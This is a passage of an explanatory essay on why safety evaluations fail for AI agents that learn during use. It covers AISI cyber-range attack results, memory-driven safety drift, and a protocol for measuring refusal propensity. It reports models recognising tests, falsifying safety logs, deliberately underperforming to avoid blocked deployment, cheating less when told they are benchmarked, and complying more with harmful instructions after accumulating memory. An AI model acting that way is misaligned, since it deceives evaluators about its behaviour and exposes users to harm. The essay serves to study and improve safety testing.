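AISI's hardest cyber test shows why some learning during a test should count toward the score. The test is a *cyber range*, a simulated computer network that testers can attack safely. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the range as having strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. It took five months to design, build and secure, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

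| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier ranges. An agent that tests an idea in hour 3 and uses the result in hour 10 has learned during the run. But the whole attack is one test item, so this learning is part of the ability AISI wanted to measure. Clearing the agent's memory every hour would have lowered the score and made the estimate of the danger less accurate.

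If the runs were independent, 12 successes in 12 attempts mean that GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network is very likely above 78%. The result is weaker evidence about other networks, because all 12 runs attacked the same one. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. No defenders were watching the network, which matters especially for learning because an agent can experiment freely when failed attempts have no consequences. On a defended network, a few noisy experiments might get it locked out.

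To test whether the experience transfers, an evaluator could save an agent's notes from Zero Energy, then run one copy of the agent with the notes and one without them on a different well-defended network. If both copies always succeeded, their success rates would not show whether the notes helped, so the evaluator should also compare time and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Constantin, so there was room to improve on the median. Twelve more runs at the median cost would total about $2,000. Building a second network would be harder, since the first took five months.

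### When a change requires a new test

Evaluators normally test a new model or a new version of an existing one. Even a modest update can matter, as AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview suggest. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts on The Last Ones, an earlier and easier range that requires 32 steps. A newer checkpoint (a saved version from training) succeeded in six of ten, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With so few attempts, a difference that large could easily be luck, but the newer checkpoint also solved Cooling Tower, an industrial-control range that no earlier model had passed.

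A rule that requires a test for each new version would miss changes that happen between versions. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that current practice is based on the assumption that a system changes only when the developer or a user deliberately changes it. If a system learns, its developer should specify in advance what else will trigger a new test.

| Change | Why the old result may no longer hold | What to test |
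|---|---|---|
| New weights or a new checkpoint | Starting ability and learning speed may both differ | Repeat the whole protocol |
| Memory lasts longer, or users begin to share it | The system can accumulate more experience | Repeat the learning phase with the new memory |
| New tools or permissions | The same skill can do more damage | Retest saved states with the new tools |
| Cheaper computing | Attackers can afford longer runs | Raise the budget on new tasks |
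| More experience than the test covered | Ability may have passed the highest tested level | Pause learning and test a snapshot |
| A forecast becomes unreliable | The system may be entering an untested state | Pause learning and test a snapshot |

METR argues that developers should test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, because employees could misuse a model or outsiders could steal it before its release. Developers have another reason to do so with a system that learns from use. It may gain months of experience from their own staff, so it could be more capable at release than when evaluators tested it.

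Developers also need to track what one system passes to another. Gong and colleagues recommend separately assessing a system's current state, each update it accepts, its trajectory over many updates, and its *lineage*, meaning the later systems that inherit its notes, skills or training data. If a developer copies an agent's library of skills into a new product, that product needs its own test, even if it uses the same model as the agent.

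## Designing alignment tests for systems that learn

An alignment test measures a *propensity*, meaning what a system tends to do in a given situation, whereas a dangerous-capability test measures what a system can do at its best. For example, an alignment test might check whether the system refuses to write malware, admits that a task failed or stops at a warning.

### Why tendencies are harder to measure than abilities

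A single success can prove that an agent has an ability, such as breaking into a well-defended network, but a single answer can't establish a propensity, because a propensity is a frequency. An agent that refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests can both refuse and comply, and the evaluator wants to know how often it does each. Rare failures take many test items to find. Even after 300 refusals in a row, the evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%.

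An agent that refuses every request gets a perfect score on harmful ones but is useless, so the highest score should not be the goal. Many situations also have no single right answer. A request to probe a company's network for weaknesses could come from its security staff or an intruder, and careful people will disagree about how much the agent should check before agreeing. The evaluator therefore needs to measure at least two rates: how often the agent refuses harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones that resemble them.

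Another problem is that test items can reveal information to the system. An item in an ability test can give away an answer or a method, and an item in a propensity test can also reveal that someone is checking. After 50 tidily worded requests for poison recipes, a system that keeps notes has seen what a safety test looks like. If the evaluator marks refusals as correct, it has also seen which answer earns credit. It could then score better without treating real users any differently. That would violate an assumption of the statistical models of learning described earlier, which is that the subject does not optimize against the test.

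### What a changed score could mean

Suppose an agent refuses fewer harmful requests at the end of a long safety test than at the start. The test may have made the agent less likely to refuse in general, including with real users. It may instead have changed the agent's behavior only in settings that look like tests. Or any equally long stretch of ordinary work might have caused the same drift.

The evaluator's response should depend on why the agent's behavior changed. If the test changed the propensity, the tested copy no longer matches the product and should not go to users. If the agent learned to recognize tests, its later scores are weak evidence of how it behaves in real use. The evaluator most needs to know about drift caused by ordinary use, which a reset before every item would hide.

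To separate these explanations, the evaluator can give copies of one snapshot different histories, then show each copy two versions of the same scenario, one with signs of a test and one without. The table shows the expected results relative to a copy with a neutral history of the same length.

| Explanation | After a history of test items | After a history of ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| The test changed the propensity | Change on both versions | No change |
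| The system learned to recognize tests | Change only on the version with signs of a test | No change |
| Use causes drift, which the test revealed | Change on both versions | Change on both versions |

Several of these can be true at once. A system may also have learned to recognize tests during training, and a reset removes neither that ability nor contamination.

### Harmless work that makes agents less safe

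*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains the best measurements of drift. The agents had fixed weights but kept a memory. After a task, the agent condensed the record and the feedback into a short entry. On later tasks, it retrieved the three most relevant entries and added them to its prompt.

In one experiment, the agent's memory held only experience from harmless tasks, on websites or in a simulated household. The researchers froze this memory and gave the agent harmful instructions. The table shows the *attack success rate*, the percentage of these instructions the agent carried out, for four of the seven models.

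| Model | Web tasks, before | Web tasks, after | Household tasks, before | Household tasks, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0 | 50.0 | 21.2 | 29.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17.0 | 23.0 | 30.1 | 39.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0 | 61.0 | 24.5 | 36.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0 | 53.0 | 25.3 | 28.6 |

Some of these rises are small enough to be luck, but the rate rose for all seven models on all three benchmarks. When the agents instead kept adding to their memory as they worked, the rate climbed early and stayed well above its starting level for every model. The models are all at least a year old, so the effects may be larger or smaller in current ones.

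A longer prompt alone could have caused the change. Geng, Chen and colleagues had reported in 2025 that accumulating context changes the beliefs of language models. An evaluator who asks a model about its values in one long conversation could therefore change its later answers by asking the earlier questions, in which case the model would be learning during the test.

Zhao and colleagues checked this explanation by removing the stored entries and padding the system's instructions to the same length. On the web tasks, GPT-4o's rate was 37% with no memory, 51% with a growing memory and 38% with padding. Claude's was 17%, 22% and 17%. The content of the entries therefore raised the rates, and their length had little or no effect.

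The memory entries described how to get things done. An entry might list the steps for lighting a burner, or for opening a container and placing something inside. None recorded when to stop. The researchers read the cases in which memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one, and traced most of them to routines of this kind. But with Claude on household tasks, 39% of the cases had a different cause. In those cases, memory had mainly fixed the format of the agent's output, which let it complete a task it had previously failed. The agent may have become more competent at harmful tasks without becoming more willing to do them, so evaluators should score what it attempts separately from what it completes.

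All of this is drift from ordinary use rather than learning from the test, because the harmful test tasks never entered the memory. Another experiment comes closer to showing that a test can change a propensity. The researchers ran the agent on 50 harmful tasks from the safety benchmarks, stored the results alongside harmless experience, and tested the agent on other tasks. When the only harmful tasks they stored were ones the agent had completed, it became less safe. When they also stored refusals, the attack success rate rose much less, but the agent completed fewer harmless tasks, apparently because it refused too often.

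The researchers chose which records went into memory, so the experiment does not show what an agent would keep on its own. Still, experience from 50 safety items was enough to shift the agent's behavior on new items, and the direction of the shift depended on how the agent had responded to those 50. An evaluator who leaves memory on during a safety test risks accidentally changing the agent's behavior in the same way.

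### Test recognition that comes from training

Research on models that recognize safety tests mostly concerns recognition learned before the test began. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) traces how this recognition developed in o3, a reasoning model, during one stage of its training. That stage consisted of reinforcement learning on capability tasks and included no alignment tests. Researchers tested saved versions of the model from the stage and measured how often its written reasoning mentioned that it might be in an alignment test. The rate rose from 2% to 20.6% over the stage.

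Counting such remarks can miss cases where a model recognizes a test but doesn't write that down. In one scenario, which tempts the model to falsify safety logs, reasoning about grading or oversight outside the story fell from 54.9% of runs to 2.7% between the end of that stage and release, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had learned to keep such reasoning out of its written thoughts. In another scenario, where a high score would supposedly block the model's deployment, such reasoning became more common, and deliberate underperformance and other misaligned actions rose from 1.7% of runs to 10.8%.

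A model's recognition that it is being tested matters to an evaluator only if it changes the model's behavior, and the evidence on that is mixed. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on work at the safety organization Apollo Research, Hobbhahn (2025) described experiments in which removing a model's awareness of the test increased covert harmful behavior and adding awareness reduced it. This suggests that safety tests make models look safer than they are.

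Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the opposite at OpenAI. They studied long tasks in which an agent has to decide how to respond to a warning, restriction or obstacle. All six models made the right decision less often in tests than in comparable situations in real use. Stating that the agent was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but stating the evaluation's purpose changed the results substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects. The gap was largest in the models that most often guessed the wrong purpose.

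A model that recognizes a test can do badly on it by misunderstanding what the evaluator wants. Suppose it finds a locked file during a task and concludes that the evaluator is measuring persistence. It may then work around the lock, even though it would have stopped and asked if it were working with a real user.

A small experiment suggests that some newer models respond to less information. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. With the sentence, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The result covers one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. It also does not directly contradict Hsu and Arnesen, because the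 sentence reveals that there is a benchmark and also hints at what it measures.

In all these studies, the models either recognized the test because of their training or read about it in the prompt, so none of the studies shows a system learning to recognize tests while taking one. But one sentence can change a model's behavior, and an agent with a memory can store a sentence, so both parts of such a process already exist. If an agent noted "requests in this format are safety checks" after item 10, it would in effect add peralice's extra line to its own prompt for item 11.

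### The argument that evaluations expire

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that current safety testing depends on developers freezing a model's weights after training, before they test and release it, a step that is easy to overlook. The test result applies to the released model because it is identical to the one tested. If the model kept updating its weights from conversations with users, the result would describe a model that no longer existed.

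The essay's example is CodeBot, an imaginary coding assistant that passes its safety tests and then learns from every suggestion that users accept, reject or correct. Three things could happen over the next six months:

- Its work with security researchers makes it better at exploiting vulnerabilities, the kind of unintended gain described earlier.
- Users object when it refuses a request. Most of them have legitimate reasons, so updates that reward user satisfaction teach it that an objection is usually a good reason to comply, and it refuses less and less. The essay calls this *refusal erosion*.
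- It picks up the formal wording and systematic questioning typical of safety tests and becomes more cautious when it meets them.

Testing the model continuously would not fully solve this, because the model would also learn from the tests. It might learn to pass them without becoming safer.

The logic is sound, but the essay has no measurements, so we can't tell from it whether an evaluation would expire in a week or in five years. Its author also thinks that continual learning at scale is some way off for leading models. Refusal erosion depends on what the updates reward. A developer could slow it by leaving conversations about refusals out of the learning data, but that might not stop it, because the same weights produce both refusals and useful skills, and an update meant for one can damage the other.

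The essay is too optimistic in treating an evaluation as valid for as long as the weights stay frozen, and in treating memory as a separate and easier problem. Zhao and colleagues tested agents with frozen weights, and the agents' safety still declined after harmless work, so evaluations can already stop being valid for agents that only keep notes.

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, the third post in a 2026 series on an online forum, makes a related argument. Developers can now do their safety work last, just before release, but they lose this *last-mover advantage*, as the post calls it, if the system keeps learning after release. A deployed agent would also learn from tasks that nobody chose with alignment in mind, whereas developers choose training tasks partly for that purpose. The post compares this to people who can become less honest about how they spend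 their time when their employers reward billable hours.

The post also suggests that agents will reflect on their goals and save their conclusions, though it acknowledges that this claim is more contested. A critic can object that an agent needs to think about how to reach a goal, not whether the goal is worth reaching. The post answers that planning already involves asking whether a subgoal is worth pursuing, and that an agent told to be both helpful and harmless will sometimes have to decide which matters more. A chatbot without memory loses that decision when the conversation ends, but an agent with memory can keep it and pass it on to any copies that share its memory.

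The post's most practical point for evaluators is that realistic tests are demanding. An agent may enter its third month with a huge store of linked experiences. An evaluator could write an artificial memory of the same size before release, but would struggle to imitate months of events in which each led to the next. Testing live copies at regular intervals avoids that problem but takes a lot of resources.

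### What resets and readable memory can do

The obvious reply is that most current agents have fixed weights and keep their memories as text, so a developer can read the memory, delete any entry, or restore the agent to the state that passed the test. The forum post largely supports this reply. It describes all of its risks as much more severe when updates are unlimited and unreadable, and expresses cautious optimism that ordinary audits will be enough for agents whose learning is limited and stored as text. The padding experiment also supports it, since GPT-4o's attack success rate returned to within about a point of its starting level once the entries were gone.

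Reading the memory is less helpful than deleting it. In the harmless-work experiments, GPT-4o became less safe as it retrieved more entries at a time, but each entry was innocent by itself, so a reviewer looking for dangerous text would have approved them all. Inspection can catch a planted instruction or a note about what safety tests look like, but evaluators have to test behavior to find this kind of drift.

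Deletion also has limits because an unsafe tendency can persist in systems derived from the deleted source. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, reviewed 683 papers and found little evidence on how to repair these systems, or on whether repaired agents stay safe once they start learning again. They note that blocking a harmful action shows only that a safeguard worked once. The memory that prompted the action may remain, so they want evaluators to keep testing as the agent learns.

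A reset can also undo changes to weights, but it discards everything useful the system has learned, and nobody can reliably remove only the harmful part. The Oxford essay proposes limiting how far a system may drift before someone has to retest it, and checking the internal features that produce refusals. If 50 such features accounted for most refusals, a developer could inspect them after every update with far less effort than testing thousands of prompts. But so far, interpretability methods have mostly described models that don't change.

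### A protocol for measuring propensity

1. Write the scenarios in matched pairs. Both versions should present the same choice, but one should include signs of a test, such as placeholder names or a sentence about a benchmark. Add harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones, and decide which responses are acceptable before seeing any. Real conversations make good raw material. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes how OpenAI replays anonymized conversations from a recent model with a new one, partly because models sometimes notice artificial tests.

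2. Measure the starting propensity with one item per fresh copy.

3. Give other copies long histories of ordinary use, such as 300 tasks each, with the feedback that real users would give, including complaints about refusals. The trajectory sandboxes described earlier could produce these histories in bulk.

4. Give a control group the same length of neutral interaction. "Neutral" needs care, because completed tasks of any kind might make an agent readier to act. Descriptive text that requires no action is a safer choice than a series of easy errands.

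5. To measure the effect of testing itself, put one more group through a conventional safety test with learning on and the usual feedback.

6. Take a snapshot of every copy and switch learning off. Run each probe on its own copy of the snapshot, give no feedback, and delete the copy afterward. Keep the transcripts out of memory stores and training data.

7. Report the results for each history separately, as in a dangerous-capability test.

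These probes cannot cover everything that happens in use. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), the company combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and deployment, and with audits in which testers look for failures. Hsu and Arnesen are starting to track the gap between test and production behavior directly, which would show whether the probes still predict what users see.

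### A worked example with refusals

Suppose an evaluator follows this protocol with harmful requests that the agent should clearly refuse. The table shows invented refusal rates.

| History before the probe | No signs of a test | Signs of a test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 96% |
| Neutral interaction | 93% | 94% |
| Ordinary use | 88% | 89% |
| Conventional safety test | 93% | 98% |

In the column without signs of a test, refusals fell by 7 points after ordinary use. They fell by 2 points in the control group, which had neutral interactions of the same length, so the content of the ordinary work accounts for the other 5. Without the control group, an evaluator would have attributed all 7 points to the work.

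The number of probes needed depends on which difference the evaluator wants to detect. For two groups with refusal rates p₁ and p₂ and independent answers, the number per group is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level.

| Comparison | Difference | Probes per group |
|---|---|---|
| No history (95%) and ordinary use (88%) | 7 points | 250 |
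| Neutral interaction (93%) and ordinary use (88%) | 5 points | 540 |
| No history (95%) and neutral interaction (93%) | 2 points | 2,200 |

A study can therefore be large enough to detect a fall in refusals but too small to show what caused it. With 250 probes per group, the evaluator would probably detect the 7-point fall but would have less than a 50% chance of detecting the 5-point difference from the control group.

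These numbers are also too low, because probes of one snapshot share a history. Suppose the true refusal rates of snapshots with the same kind of history have a standard deviation of 3 points. If the evaluator ran one history of each kind and gave each snapshot 540 probes, the 5-point difference would have a standard error of 4.6 points, making the result nearly worthless. With 20 histories of each kind and 50 probes per snapshot, the standard error would fall to 1.6 points.

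The second design uses 1,000 probes per group. If the starting group also gets 1,000, the 95% interval for the total fall is about 4 to 10 points, and the interval for the part due to ordinary work is about 2 to 8. The interval for the 2-point effect of neutral interaction includes zero. The evaluator can therefore conclude that ordinary work made the agent refuse less, but not that a long history does so regardless of its content. A pilot should replace the assumed 3 points with a measured figure.

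The last row of the first table would mislead anyone who kept retesting the same copy. After the conventional safety test, the agent refuses 98% of requests that look like test items, which seems better than the original 96%. Without signs of a test it refuses 93%, the same as after neutral interaction. It has learned to recognize the test, and real users get no benefit. The gap between the two columns is 5 points after the safety test and 1 point after neutral interaction. With 1,000 pairs of probes per group, the 95% interval for the 4-point difference between those gaps is about 1 to 7 points. This assumes that a history that lowers refusals lowers them equally in both versions of a probe.

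How bad the fall to 88% is depends on how often the agent refuses harmless requests. If it wrongly refused 12% of them at the start and refuses 4% after ordinary use, it has become more willing to comply with everyone, and the developer has to weigh more help for honest users against more help for dangerous ones. If it still wrongly refuses 12%, ordinary use has made the agent less safe without making it less likely to turn honest users away.
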